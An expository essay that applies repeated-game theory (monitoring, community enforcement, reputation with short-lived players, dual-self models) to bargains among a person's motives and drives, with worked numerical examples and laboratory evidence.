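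This result also changes an earlier conclusion about frequent dealings. When the work motive and the rest motive could see clearly what the other did, dividing their time by the day instead of the week made the plan easier to sustain. But if a week's evidence is spread evenly over seven days, each day provides only about one seventh of it. The parts discount the future less between rounds, but they also learn less in each round, and the two effects roughly cancel out.

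Sugaya and Wolitzky show that their bound is the best possible, up to constant factors, when monitoring is public and both discounting and detectability are low. If detectability is high enough relative to 1 − δ, players can reach any payoffs that give each of them more than a stage-game equilibrium does. This result assumes that each player's conduct produces its own independent signal, like the two traces in the shared day.

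### When the parts don't know exactly how patient they are

The probabilities in the belief-free rule depend on δ. If δ is 0.9, a part that kept to the plan and got a bad impression has to keep again with probability 0.44. If δ is 0.95, that probability has to be 0.74. If the parts use the probabilities for 0.9 when δ is really 0.95, each part strictly prefers to keep to the plan every day, because the future matters more to it than it would at 0.9. But a part that always keeps never punishes, so the other can grab without being punished.

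Cavounidis and colleagues study equilibria whose strategies remain optimal at every sufficiently high discount factor, which avoids this problem. They call these Blackwell equilibria, after the mathematician David Blackwell, who used the same criterion for decisions by a single agent. They argue that people are often unsure how long a relationship will last. A player may also represent a group whose members differ in patience, and a strategy that is optimal for all of them doesn't depend on which member's patience is used.

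The requirement becomes more restrictive as monitoring gets worse. It rules out little when players see one another's actions perfectly, and a folk theorem still holds with a slightly different minmax payoff. With noisy public signals and no shared lottery, players can generally use only pure actions or equilibria of the stage game. The four-day punishment in the shared day still works, because it holds at every δ from about 0.82 upward, but the gain from randomising in Cavounidis and colleagues' example disappears.

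With private signals whose errors are independent, the only Blackwell equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma is to defect in every round. Cooperation would require the players to be exactly indifferent, and no strategy can keep them indifferent at several discount factors at once. The folk theorem for private monitoring still holds, because there the players can fit their strategies to one known discount factor δ. But the result suggests that a deal between parts with separate impressions could be fragile if its success depends on such a precise fit.

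### What people do with noisy signals

In the laboratory, people cooperate under private monitoring much more than this theory might suggest. Aoyagi and colleagues had 206 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas with a 0.9 probability of continuing after each round. One group saw their partner's actions directly. In the other two groups, each action produced a signal that was wrong 10% of the time. Both players saw both signals in the public monitoring group, while players in the private monitoring group saw only the signal about their partner's action. Expected payoffs were the same in all three groups. The table gives the results, and its first two rows cover the last four games of each session.

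| | Perfect | Public | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in the first round | 65% | 73% | 61% |
| Cooperation in all rounds | 46% | 58% | 46% |
| Cooperated again after cooperating and seeing a bad signal | 41% | 55% | 47% |
| Resumed cooperation after defecting and seeing a good signal | 22% | 47% | 35% |
| Estimated share of strategies that tolerate a single bad signal | 33% | 48% | 51% |

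Compared with perfect monitoring, cooperation over all rounds was no lower under private monitoring and significantly higher under public monitoring. In an earlier experiment by Aoyagi and Fréchette, however, noise in a public signal reduced cooperation. Under private monitoring, first-round cooperation was 26 percentage points higher than data from other experiments would predict for a one-round game, so the prospect of future rounds still mattered.

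People coped with noise largely by tolerating some bad signals. With the payoffs in Aoyagi and colleagues' experiment, two players who defected forever after a bad public signal would get only 37% of the gain from full cooperation. Under private monitoring, an estimated 20% of subjects kept a rough count of good and bad signals and defected when the bad ones outnumbered the good. Another 10% defected permanently only after three bad signals in a row.

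The participants do not seem to have been playing the simplest belief-free equilibrium, in which people respond less to the latest signal when monitoring is perfect than when it is noisy. Over all rounds, they responded more when it was perfect. A good signal instead of a bad one raised cooperation by 35 percentage points under perfect monitoring, compared with 25 under public and 30 under private. So cooperation under private monitoring probably depends more on people giving each other the benefit of the doubt than on careful randomising.

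Clearer evidence can make people less willing to do so. *Sustaining Cooperation with Correlated Information* (Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler, 2024) reports an experiment with public signals that were wrong 20% of the time. In one treatment, the two signals always matched if both players had chosen the same action, so a mismatch proved that somebody had defected. In the other, the errors were independent. The threshold continuation probability for a cooperative equilibrium was 0.54 in the first treatment and 0.81 in the second. The experiment used 0.8 in both.

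The theory predicted more cooperation with matching signals, where a mismatch proved a defection, but the cooperation rates were 78% with matching signals and 79% with independent signals. Bao and colleagues estimate that 40% of the players with matching signals defected forever after the first mismatch. With independent signals, 76% of players always cooperated. Over the first five rounds, cooperation fell by 19 percentage points with matching signals and by 9 with independent signals.

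Players in both treatments could chat for two minutes before each game, and almost all used the time to coordinate. The talk may have made them more trusting than the theory assumes. Since 0.8 is also very close to 0.81, the experiment is a weak test of whether cooperation would fail where no cooperative equilibrium exists. It gives stronger evidence that people punish more harshly when they can be certain.

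### What the parts of a person have to go on

None of these experiments studied the motives within a person, so the comparison here is an inference. A person's motives act through one body and draw on much the same memory, which suggests that their monitoring is mostly public. Monitoring can stay public even when the memory is wrong. If someone remembers a productive afternoon as a wasted one, every motive that relies on that memory shares the mistake, and none is uncertain about what the others believe.

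Monitoring would be more private if different motives drew on different memories. A person may mainly recall evenings lost to work when tired, and evenings lost to television after a good breakfast. Each motive could then feel cheated while the other had no sign that a punishment was due. People may also misremember why they acted, which is also a problem for bargains between successive selves.

Observed behaviour is a shared signal too, but it usually shows what the whole person did, not which motive was responsible. A chapter may be late because the rest motive took extra evenings, or because the work motive kept the person up so late that the next day was useless. With many parts, it is even harder to tell from a single overall result what any one of them did.

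A person could improve the evidence by recording when she starts and stops work and when she goes to bed, instead of only judging whether the day went well. The record would work like the two traces, so the motive that took too much time could give some back and neither would have to spoil the following days. But if motives respond to evidence as Bao and colleagues' players did, a very exact record might also make them less willing to overlook a single late night.

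## Can many parts police one another?

Most of the deals so far relied on the victim to punish a breach. That works when the same two parties keep meeting, but a part of a large agent might cheat another and not deal with it again for a long time. Community enforcement addresses this problem by having parties that the cheat never wronged punish it too.

Suppose eight parts meet in random pairs each day and play the shared-day game, with payoffs of 3, 5, 0 and 1. No part can recognise its partner or see what happens in other pairs. Each follows a contagion strategy. It keeps to the plan until it grabs or meets a part that grabs, and from then on it grabs against everyone.

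If one part grabs on Monday, its partner has seen a breach, so two parts grab on Tuesday. If those two meet other parts, four grab on Wednesday. If those four also meet parts that have not yet seen a breach, all eight grab on Thursday. The spread is usually slower, because parts that are already grabbing sometimes meet each other. The chance that all eight grab on Thursday is about 20%, and the breach takes a little over four days on average to reach everyone. As Deb and González-Díaz (2019) point out, the spreading defection is also how parts learn that someone has cheated.

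### What deters the first breach

*Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) gives an example of a community that sustains cooperation even though each member knows only its own experience. The cheat loses because the defection it started eventually spreads back to it. In the group of eight, a part that grabs on Monday and keeps grabbing gets 5 that day, then an average of 4.4 on Tuesday, 3.4 on Wednesday and 2.2 on Thursday, and its payoff keeps falling towards 1. Cheating therefore yields more than the steady 3 for the first three days and less after that. To deter it, δ must be at least about 0.77, compared with 0.5 for a fixed pair.

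The victims must also be willing to spread the punishment. A part that has just been cheated can gain by grabbing from its next partner, but this makes everyone start grabbing sooner. With the payoffs above, the immediate gain always outweighs that later loss, though it may not if the temptation is smaller.

Suppose a part that grabs alone gets 3.5 instead of 5, and δ is 0.9. On the day after the breach, the victim gets about 0.57 more on average by grabbing than by keeping the deal. But if it keeps the deal that day, the defection probably reaches one part fewer, which is worth about 0.71 to the victim later. The victim therefore does better by keeping the deal, so the threat to punish the first cheat is not credible. With a payoff of 3.5 for grabbing alone, contagion enforces the deal only if δ is between about 0.52 and 0.80. The parts cheat if δ is lower, and if it is higher they are too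 patient to punish a cheat.

Kandori avoided the problem by assuming that a player who cooperates with a defector loses enough to make staying quiet unattractive. In 1994, Glenn Ellison showed that a shared random signal can solve it instead. Suppose all eight parts see the same lottery every night, and with probability one sixth it ends any punishment and returns everyone to the plan. The victim then gives the next day of punishment a weight of 0.9 × 5/6 = 0.75. Sparing one part is worth only about 0.51 to the victim, less than the 0.57 it gains by grabbing, so it spreads the punishment. The threat still deters the first breach because 0.75 is well above the 0.52 needed. The lottery also limits the damage, since punishment lasts six days on average instead of forever.

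### One mistake or one bad member

Under contagion, an accidental grab has the same effect as a deliberate one. If each of the eight parts grabs by mistake on 1% of days, the first mistake comes after about 13 days on average, and without a lottery the plan then collapses permanently.

A part that always grabs does more harm, because it restarts the contagion after every amnesty. Ellison warned that contagion would fail if one player were "crazy" and always defected. In *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020) show that no other strategy would do much better in large anonymous groups that may include such players. In their model, each player may be a "bad" type that always takes the same action, such as defecting, and nobody knows how many bad types there are.

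If an ordinary part grabs every day, it looks to the rest of the group like one more bad part. In a large group, 101 bad parts are nearly as likely as 100, so the others can hardly be responding to the difference. An ordinary part that always grabs can therefore expect almost the same payoff as a bad part. If ordinary parts often kept to the plan, bad parts would do clearly better than ordinary ones, and the ordinary ones would copy them. In equilibrium, ordinary parts must therefore grab almost all the time.

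This argument doesn't depend on how patient the players are or how well they can observe one another's actions. If each part independently has a 1% chance of being bad, Sugaya and Wolitzky's bound, applied to the shared-day payoffs, implies that ordinary parts keep to the plan at most about 24% of the time in a group of 10,000 and at most 2.4% in a group of a million. The bound rules out nothing for a group of eight, and it no longer holds if everyone knows exactly how many bad parts there are.

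Anonymity matters because it prevents the other parts from singling out a bad one. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Bad apples in symmetric repeated games*, drop the assumption of anonymity and find that cooperation depends on whether the group can hold a defector below the average payoff. If players recognise their partners and see everything that happens, they can defect against a known cheat while cooperating with everyone else, which makes cooperation among the ordinary players possible again.

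Recognition is not enough when everybody shares the benefits of cooperation. Suppose each member of a large group can work, which benefits all the others, and can also send money to members who work. A member who does neither still does better than average, so others copy it and work stops. Compulsory fines on those who don't contribute can fix this, but rewards for contributors cannot. Within a person, many parts might benefit from good health whether or not they contribute to it. The others could restrain a part that doesn't contribute only if they could take away something that it alone values.

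### Why tolerance suits small stakes

A group can make contagion less fragile by ignoring most failures. *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement and the Strength of Small Stakes* (Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2024) studies a very large population whose members meet in random pairs. If both partners cooperate, their project succeeds with probability *p*, and if either defects, it fails. Each player can see its partner's past successes and failures, but not who was to blame for the failures.

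Players start in good standing. When a meeting fails, a public lottery usually leaves both partners' standing unchanged, but occasionally it makes them both outcasts. Everyone defects against an outcast, so any meeting with one fails and may make an innocent partner an outcast too. Players leave at random and newcomers with clean records replace them, so the share in good standing stays constant. Fudenberg and Wolitzky prove that, when players expect to stay long enough, this tolerant form of contagion is the best equilibrium in which no pair ever plays one equilibrium of their meeting when another would be better for both.

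They compare it with fixed pairs that use the same kind of lottery. The table applies their formulas to the shared day with *p* at 0.9 and gives the share of the gain from full cooperation that patient players can achieve. In the last row, players may also refuse to deal with a partner, and a refusal doesn't count as a failure.

| Payoff from grabbing alone | 3.5 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pairs | 97% | 94% | 89% |
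| Random partners | 92% | 69% | 0% |
| Random partners who can refuse to deal | 95% | 89% | 79% |

Fixed pairs and random matching both do worse as the temptation grows, but random matching gets worse much faster. A larger temptation requires a harsher response to failure. In a fixed pair, that response hurts only the two partners, but in a community it also spreads to players whose own projects never failed by chance. Refusing to deal with outcasts stops the spread because meeting one no longer damages a player's record.

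Fixed pairs do better in every column, so random matching is worthwhile only if it has some other advantage, such as access to more specialised partners. That advantage is most likely to outweigh the losses when the temptation to cheat is small. Fudenberg and Wolitzky conclude that communities are better suited to low-stakes dealings, such as giving advice, than to high-stakes ones. They assume that temptation rises faster than the benefit of cooperation as the stakes rise, an assumption they call standard but for which they know of no direct evidence. They also note that random partners can sometimes do as well as fixed pairs if two outcasts who meet defect against each other even though both would prefer to cooperate.

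### Labels, and what happens when players can erase them

Contagion punishes innocent parts because nobody knows who started it. Kandori's second result avoids this by giving each player a label, such as a reputation, membership or licence, that changes with its conduct according to fixed rules. A community of patient players can then achieve any mutually beneficial outcome.

In the shared day, a part that breaks the plan could be labeled guilty the next day. It would have to keep to the plan while its new partner grabbed, and would then be innocent again. The threshold for δ is 2/3, the same as for one day of repayment in a fixed pair, and it does not rise with the size of the group. But whoever keeps the labels must base a part's new label on its partner's label as well as its own action, because a part that grabs from a guilty partner is following the rules and should stay innocent.

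Labels also lose much of their value if players can edit them. Online sellers sometimes use bribes or threats to remove bad reviews. *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2024) models large populations in which each player sees a signal of its own conduct after every meeting and decides whether to add it to its record. Future partners see the record, but not the player's age or the signals it left out.

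Pei shows that a long good record stops being valuable when players live long enough and can hide bad signals, even if they can't invent good ones. A player with a strictly dominant action, one that gives it more today whatever the others do, will choose something else only if a good signal would noticeably improve its future. Since it can always erase a signal, its prospects never get worse, and they can't improve without limit. Once its record is good enough, it has nothing left to gain and takes its dominant action every time. If players live for a very long time, most of them reach this point, so in every equilibrium they almost always play their dominant actions, which in the shared day means grabbing.

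The theorem lets players' expected lifespans grow while holding fixed how much they value the next period if they survive. It also requires that a player's partners cannot change which signals the player's action might produce. When lifespans are intermediate, some cooperation can survive if defecting is more tempting against a cooperator than against a defector. The shared day meets this condition, because grabbing gains 2 against a part that keeps and 1 against a part that grabs. In Pei's example, players who have cooperated at least once become seniors and defect from then on. Juniors cooperate with seniors, and sometimes with one another, in order to become seniors, but this works only if there are not too many seniors to support.

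### What strangers do in the laboratory

Gabriele Camera and Marco Casari tested cooperation among strangers in an experiment published in 2009. Participants played prisoner's dilemmas in groups of four, with random pairings each round and a 95% chance of another round after each one. In the basic version, they could not identify their partner and saw only their own pair's results. They cooperated about 60% of the time, so random matching did not prevent cooperation in a group this small.

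In another version, everyone could see the actions in both pairs but not who had taken them, and this did not raise cooperation much. Cooperation was clearly higher when participants could see one another's identities and past actions, and also when they could pay to reduce a partner's earnings. People seemed to prefer responding to the individual who had defected over punishing everyone. This suggests that players given a choice would use something closer to labels than to contagion.

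Four people are too few to test the theory of large groups. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Repeated Games with Many Players*, cite a later experiment by Camera, Casari and Maria Bigoni as evidence that cooperation is harder to sustain in larger groups.

### How much information does each part need?

If nobody ever makes a mistake, a single daily signal can be enough to police a group of any size. It only has to show whether everyone kept to the plan or somebody grabbed, because any one breach changes it. But if each of 1,000 parts grabs by accident on 1% of days, the signal will be bad almost every day. One part's choice then affects the signal only when none of the other 999 has slipped, which happens on about one day in 23,000.

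Sugaya and Wolitzky generalise this example using mutual information, a measure from information theory. In their model, each player's action produces an individual outcome that depends partly on chance, with the chance element independent across players. A signal gives some information about these outcomes. The mutual information between the signal and the outcomes is how much the signal reduces uncertainty about the outcomes, on average. Channel capacity, *C*, is the largest value mutual information can take, given the behaviour open to the players. With *N* players, the capacity per head is *C*/*N*.

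They prove that in any Nash equilibrium

average gain from deviating ≤ *K* × √[δ/(1 − δ) × *C*/*N*],

where *K* depends only on the range of payoffs and the amount of noise. The left side is how much players could gain on average by choosing what is best for them today, so it measures how far they are cooperating against their immediate interests. If capacity per head is much smaller than the discount rate, 1 − δ, the right side is close to zero. The players then behave almost as they would in a single round. As with their earlier bound on patience and monitoring, pooling the information does not help.

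A signal with two possible values carries at most one bit, however many players there are. If such a signal provides just enough information for ten parts when δ is 0.9, then 1,000 parts need δ/(1 − δ) to be a hundred times as large, so δ must be about 0.999. Other aggregate signals, such as a market price or a team's total output, have the same problem.

Capacity per member need not fall as the group grows. In a ratings system, each new member adds a rating. When players meet in random pairs, each sees what its own partner did, so the group's total information also grows with its size. This condition is necessary for cooperation but not sufficient, because the information may still be too scattered for anyone to use.

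The near-converse shows that the condition is not far from sufficient if the information is public and concerns each player separately. Suppose the group audits every player with the same small probability each round and publishes what it finds. Patient players can then achieve any payoffs that are comfortably better than those of a stage-game equilibrium, provided that

(1 − δ) × *N* × log *N* / *C*

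is close enough to zero. The impossibility result has the same expression without log *N*, which is only about 7 for a thousand players and 14 for a million. A large group therefore doesn't have to watch everyone all the time, but each member must face a real chance of an individual check.

The group must also use this information to punish individuals. Sugaya and Wolitzky find that if it can only reward or punish everyone together, 1/(1 − δ) must grow exponentially with the number of players. The best collective scheme punishes everyone when too few individual outcomes are good, but one player's conduct almost never decides whether the group is punished. Their example is Quebec's maple syrup federation, which has more than 7,000 producers and controls over 90% of Canadian production. It monitors each producer's sales and can impound the syrup of those who break its rules, so it doesn't have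 to threaten a price war.

### Pairs, records or a common signal

No study here examined the parts of a single agent, so applying the results to one is an inference. They suggest that a common signal works only for a small number of parts. A person's general mood or energy might show that one of two motives has taken too much, but it could hardly discipline hundreds of small habits. Each habit would have almost no effect on the mood, and would be harmed by a bad mood whether or not it had contributed. A threat to abandon the whole plan after a bad week would fail for the same reason.

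Lasting pairs of parts need much less information than a large anonymous group. If a habit of checking messages mostly competes with the same work routine, the two can respond directly to each other without information from the person's other parts. They can also sustain a deal with less patience, and if it fails, the failure need not spread. But such pairs cannot easily manage something that every part draws on, such as sleep.

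For shared resources, the parts would probably need separate records. A diary showing which activity used each hour becomes more informative as the number of activities grows, and even occasional checks could be enough. Memory might provide a similar record, but a part that influences what the person remembers could erase its own breaches. If the motive to rest can make the person forget a lost evening, the other motives are like Pei's players, who see only what their partners chose to keep. A diary would be harder to edit if the person filled it in at the time, before knowing how the day will turn out.

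Some parts may also be unable to respond to incentives. A reflex or a compulsion might break the deal every day whatever the consequences, like the players who always defect. The other parts could still cooperate if they could recognise it and limit what it gets. A body can also suppress cheating cells without relying on repeated dealings. If neither kind of control is possible, a part that could have kept the deal has little reason to, because it is treated nearly the same as one that never would.

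## Can a lasting part deal with drives that come and go?

A reflex doesn't respond to consequences, but a craving or a mood may if the consequences arrive before the feeling fades. Game theorists call a player short-lived if it acts once or briefly and cares only about its payoff at that time, so nobody can reward or punish it later. A long-lived player, such as a person's lasting concern for her health, stays in the game and faces one short-lived player after another.

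Suppose a new craving arrives each morning and takes the place of the rest motive in the shared day. Each craving gets more by grabbing than by keeping to the plan, whatever the work motive does, and tomorrow does not matter to it, so it grabs. The work motive also grabs, however patient it is.

*Repeated Games with Long-run and Short-run Players* (Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin, 1990) points out that this depends on who moves first. If the craving has to choose first and the work motive can respond on the same day, a craving that keeps to the plan gets 3 and one that grabs gets 1. The work motive has a reason not to exploit a cooperative craving, because later cravings would then grab. The work motive's δ must still be at least 1/2, but the craving needs no patience.

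### A dinner worth waiting for

A deal can also work without an immediate response if the drive benefits from cooperating whenever it expects the other side to cooperate. Suppose a person gets hungry every afternoon, and each afternoon's hunger is a new player. Her hunger can make her snack, or it can wait for dinner. At the same time, before it is clear whether she will snack, her health motive determines whether she puts a proper dinner in the oven. In the table, the first number in each cell is the health motive's payoff.

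| | Hunger waits | Hunger snacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Health motive cooks** | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Health motive doesn't cook** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Cooking always lowers the health motive's payoff by 1, so if there were only one day, it wouldn't cook and the hunger would snack. If the hunger believes dinner will come with probability *p*, waiting is worth 3*p* to it and snacking is worth 1 + *p*, so it waits if *p* is at least 1/2.

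Suppose each hunger waits if dinner has appeared every day so far, and snacks otherwise. The health motive gets 2 a day if it cooks every day. If it stops, it gets 3 once and 1 a day after that, so it cooks if δ ≥ 1/2. The deal holds even though each hunger lasts only one afternoon, because the health motive would lose future payoffs if it stopped cooking.

### The floor and the ceiling

For games with short-lived players, Fudenberg and colleagues add to the folk theorem the condition that each of these players always chooses what is best for it now. This condition changes both the best and the worst that the lasting player can get.

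The lasting part's worst payoff is higher when it faces short-lived players, because they won't carry out a punishment that lowers their own payoff. In an earlier version of the shared day, a part could shut the day down by accepting a lower payoff itself, and this threat lowered the other part's minmax payoff from 1 to 0. A craving would never do this, so a work motive that faces only cravings can always get at least 1.

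The best the health motive can do depends on what the drives can observe. Suppose it lets a fair coin decide whether to cook, and later hungers can check that it followed the coin. Each hunger then has an even chance of dinner, which is just enough to make it willing to wait. The health motive averages 2.5 a day, because it gets 2 when it cooks and 3 when it doesn't.

If the hungers can see only whether there was dinner, the health motive can never average more than 2. It will toss the coin honestly only if it does equally well whichever way the coin lands. An evening without dinner gets it an extra 1, so later hungers must snack often enough to cancel that gain. Its total is then the same as if the coin had come up "cook" every time. Two lasting parts would not have this problem, because each can secure the other's cooperation through the threat of future punishment, without randomising.

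In the dinner game, the health motive can at least get its 2 a day by always cooking. In Fudenberg and colleagues' example, the ceiling falls from 3 to 2, and the lasting player gets 0 if it always takes the same action, so it must randomise and accept the loss. Greater patience doesn't help unless the player doesn't discount at all and cares only about its long-run average, in which case the loss disappears.

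The short-lived players can enforce such a limit with a simple rule. They can compare what the lasting player has earned so far with a target. While it is behind the target, they let it earn more, and when it gets too far ahead, they play the equilibrium of the one-day game.

### How six days can build a reputation

The deal over dinner is only one equilibrium. In another, the hungers snack every day and the health motive never cooks. *Reputations in Repeated Games*, a survey by Mailath and Samuelson (2013), explains why a long record of good conduct doesn't rule this out. The game after a hundred dinners is the same as the game before the first, so the theory gives the next hunger no reason to be more trusting.

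Slight uncertainty about the lasting part changes this. Suppose each hunger initially believes there is a 1% chance that the health motive is committed, meaning it always cooks. Otherwise it is an ordinary health motive with the payoffs in the table. Every hunger knows whether there was dinner on earlier days.

A hunger snacks only if it gives dinner a probability of at most 1/2. If dinner then appears, the next hunger divides the earlier belief in commitment by that probability, so the belief at least doubles. Starting from 1%, six such surprises raise it to at least 64%. Commitment alone then makes dinner more likely than not, so every later hunger waits. At most six hungers can therefore snack while the health motive keeps cooking. They don't have to be the first six, because the dinners in between never lower the belief.

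An ordinary health motive can take advantage of this by cooking every day. At worst, it gets 0 for six days and 2 a day from then on, equivalent to a steady 2δ<sup>6</sup> a day. It must get at least this much in every equilibrium, or it would switch to cooking every day. This minimum is about 1.06 a day when δ is 0.9 and 1.88 when δ is 0.99. If the health motive is very patient, the equilibrium in which it gets 1 a day no longer exists.

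Levine and Fudenberg (1989) prove this in general in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*. They consider the fixed action the lasting player would most like to commit to. If its opponents think there is any chance that it always takes that action, its payoff in every equilibrium is above a bound that approaches the payoff from commitment as δ approaches 1.

The initial belief can be tiny. If it is one in a million, at most nineteen hungers can hold out. How much assurance each drive needs matters more. If a hunger waited only when dinner was at least 90% likely, each surprise might raise the belief by only a ninth, and as many as 43 hungers could hold out even with an initial belief of 1%.

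### Promises that nobody tests

The six-day limit depends on the hungers seeing dinner appear even after they have snacked. Suppose instead that dinner takes ten minutes to make. The health motive now promises dinner only after seeing that the person hasn't snacked.

If every hunger expects the health motive to break its promise, every hunger snacks, and the motive never gets a chance to keep it. The hungers then can't tell a motive that would always have cooked from one that never would. Their belief that the motive is committed therefore stays at 1%, and waiting is worth only 0.03 to a hunger that could get 1 by snacking. Levine and Fudenberg have to modify their bound when players don't move simultaneously, because opponents may be unable to tell different strategies apart.

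This kind of distrust could end by accident. If the person forgets to snack one day, a patient health motive has good reason to cook that evening. It could also cook on days when she has snacked, at a loss of 1 each time, but this would build trust only if the hungers thought such generosity possible.

Efforts to protect a reputation can also backfire. The dissertation *Essays on reputation and repeated games* examines a game by Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki in which reputation is bad for everyone. Customers worry that a mechanic may be the kind who replaces every engine. An honest mechanic avoids replacing engines even when they need it, so that he won't look dishonest. Customers who expect this gain nothing from visiting him, so they stay away, and he loses the chance to prove his honesty.

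### Why a reputation wears out

A reputation is also less secure if the drives have only indirect evidence of what the lasting part did. Suppose the only evidence available to each new hunger is whether earlier evenings felt satisfying. An evening feels satisfying with probability 0.9 if the health motive cooked and 0.4 if it didn't.

If the hungers know that the health motive is an ordinary one, it can now average at most 1.8 a day, however patient it is. As in the noisy shared day, the punishment that deters cheating also has to be carried out after bad luck. The health motive must lose at least 2 for each bad evening, and a tenth of evenings are bad even when it cooks. Two lasting parts could avoid much of this loss by compensating each other later, but a hunger that has passed cannot be compensated.

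The hungers' doubt about the health motive's type helps here too. If the health motive is patient enough, its average payoff, calculated from the first day, must be close to 2. But Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, prove that the reputation cannot last if the health motive is an ordinary one, because the hungers will eventually become almost certain that it is.

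To see why, suppose an ordinary health motive cooked every day. Its evenings would look just like those of a committed one, so the hungers would learn nothing from a bad evening and their trust would not change. But then the health motive could skip dinner without consequences, so in equilibrium it must sometimes skip. Each time, it risks very little. If the hungers are 60% sure that it is committed, and think an ordinary one would cook 98% of the time, a bad evening lowers their belief only to about 58%. But many small lapses make bad evenings slightly more common than they would be with a committed motive, and over a long enough time the hungers notice.

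The two results are compatible because one holds the initial belief fixed and the other holds the part's patience fixed. If the part is patient enough given the initial belief, it benefits from its reputation for so long that the eventual loss hardly affects its average payoff. But at any given level of patience, the belief eventually becomes too small to protect the part. So early drives may have a more reliable partner than late ones.

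A reputation can last if the drives see every action, because a single lapse then reveals the truth about the lasting part and can end their trust for good. It can also last if new doubt about the lasting part keeps arising. Cripps and colleagues suggest models in which a player's type may change over time. A person who knows that her priorities sometimes change might always have some reason to think her resolve is now genuine.

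### Cooperation among members who all leave

So far, one part has stayed while the others came and went. In 1986, the economist Jacques Crémer showed that an organisation can sustain cooperation even if every member eventually leaves, as long as they leave at different times. Although each member has a known last day, the group has no final day from which cooperation must unravel.

Suppose each mood lasts two days and a new one arrives every day, so a young mood always shares the day with an old one. Each day, the two play the shared-day game. The old mood grabs because it has no future. The young one keeps to the plan if the old one behaved properly when it was young. Otherwise, it grabs.

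A young mood that keeps gets 0 today and 5 tomorrow. If it grabs, it gets 1 on each day, because the next young mood will grab too. It therefore keeps if

5δ ≥ 1 + δ,

which requires δ to be only 1/4. The threat is credible because grabbing is also the best response to an old mood that grabs. The next young mood must be able to tell a breach from a justified punishment, which needs the same kind of record as the labels in a large community.

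The losses shrink if members stay longer. Suppose the members of an organisation each stay for ten periods and leave one at a time. The group can excuse whoever is about to leave and still have nine tenths of its members working. A member in its ninth period works because it wants the others to work in its tenth, when it will be excused.

This solution works only if members overlap and last long enough to be rewarded. It might suit slow changes of mood or interest better than cravings that last a few minutes, since one craving may end before the next begins.

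### Paying for control instead

The lasting part may not need the drive's consent. *A Dual-Self Model of Impulse Control* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2006) models a person as a series of short-run selves that care only about the present and a patient long-run self that values the present in the same way but also cares about the future.

In each period, the long-run self first decides how much self-control to use. Self-control changes what the short-run self wants, but it lowers the utility of both. The short-run self then does whatever it now prefers. The long-run self can't commit in advance, so it must decide again each period.

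Suppose eating a cake raises a person's payoff by 10 today and lowers it by 15 tomorrow. With δ at 0.9, the long-run self values eating it at 10 − 0.9 × 15 = −3.5, so it would rather she didn't. If self-control lowers her payoff by 0.4 for each unit of pleasure forgone, she loses 4 by resisting, which is more than the 3.5 she loses by eating, so she eats the cake. If self-control lowers it by 0.3 per unit, she loses only 3 by resisting, so she doesn't eat it.

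Not buying a cake takes less self-control than resisting it the next day. A short-run self doesn't care about tomorrow's pleasures, so the long-run self can influence decisions about them with almost no effort. Fudenberg and Levine use this to explain why people might save money that goes into a bank account but spend a small cash windfall at once. They also cite experiments in which people found temptation harder to resist when they had to keep something else in mind, which fits the idea that self-control takes effort.

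This is control rather than a deal, because the short-run self gets nothing in return for giving way. The long-run self makes no promise it could break, and no threat depends on what later selves will do. A short-run self's choice depends only on its present preferences, so its expectations about what the long-run self will do next don't matter. Under Fudenberg and Levine's assumptions, the game has the same solutions as a problem with one decision-maker who accounts for the cost of self-control. In their applications this usually gives a single prediction, whereas the dinner game has many equilibria when there is no doubt about types.

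The two accounts also imply different behaviour. If a person and her hunger have a deal, skipping a promised dinner should make the next day's hunger harder to put off, while keeping the promise should not. In the 2006 model, neither should make any difference. *Timing and Self Control* (Fudenberg and Levine 2012) lets the difficulty of self-control depend on how much of it the person has used recently. If recent use makes further control harder, the next craving should be harder to resist after she has resisted one, whether or not she rewarded herself for doing so. An experiment could try to distinguish control from a deal by having people resist the same temptations and varying only whether they receive the reward they promised themselves.

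### Is today's hunger the same player as yesterday's?

Hunger comes back, so it might be a long-lived player that acts only now and then. Ordinary reciprocity would then be possible, but longer gaps between appearances would weaken it. Suppose a part values each day at 0.97 of the day before, and a craving that returns every three weeks plays the shared-day game with the work motive. The weight on their next meeting is 0.97<sup>21</sup>, or about 0.53, so a deal can barely hold. If the craving returns every thirty days, the weight is about 0.40, and the deal fails. The work motive would have more to lose if other cravings also learned of its breaches and responded before this one returned.

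A drive could also be harder to bargain with if it lasted. A short-lived hunger waits once dinner seems likely enough, but a long-lived one might keep snacking in the hope of better terms, so the six-day limit would no longer apply.

Whether a returning drive counts as one player depends on whether its behaviour reflects how the person treated it before, and whether it responds now to what it would get in later episodes. Reputation needs only the first, because each episode of hunger can learn from past dinners without caring about future ones. Reciprocal punishment needs both, because a drive that doesn't care about next week can't be deterred by what would happen then.

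These models don't establish which kind of player real drives are, so any answer is an inference. Many drives seem to have the first property but little of the second. Someone whose evening meals are reliable may find it easier to wait for them, but the promise of a larger meal next month is unlikely to calm a hungry person now. If so, lasting motives and drives would resemble an established firm and its one-time customers more than two partners in a long relationship. The lasting part could earn a drive's cooperation by keeping its promises, but it would have to deliver each reward while the drive was still active.

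Learning could blur this distinction. If giving way has repeatedly led to a reward, a drive may come to give way more readily, much as it would if it cared about the future. A deal could then hold even though no single episode of the drive looks ahead. But because the drive would be responding to past rewards, it might keep giving way for a while after the lasting part had stopped keeping its side of the deal.

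## Is willpower a bargain among successive selves?

A person's plans can fail even if she has no drives that come and go. In the 1950s, the economist Robert Strotz pointed out that her ranking of two future rewards may change just because time passes. She may prefer the larger, later reward while both are distant, then prefer the smaller one once she can have it immediately. Economists call this time inconsistency. As a result, the self that makes a plan and the self that has to carry it out have different interests.

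The discounting used so far doesn't create this conflict. If each day of delay multiplies a reward's value by δ, the ratio between two rewards' values depends only on the time between them, so it stays the same as both get closer. This is exponential discounting. Under hyperbolic discounting, value falls steeply over short delays and slowly over long ones. In its simplest form,

value = amount / (1 + delay).

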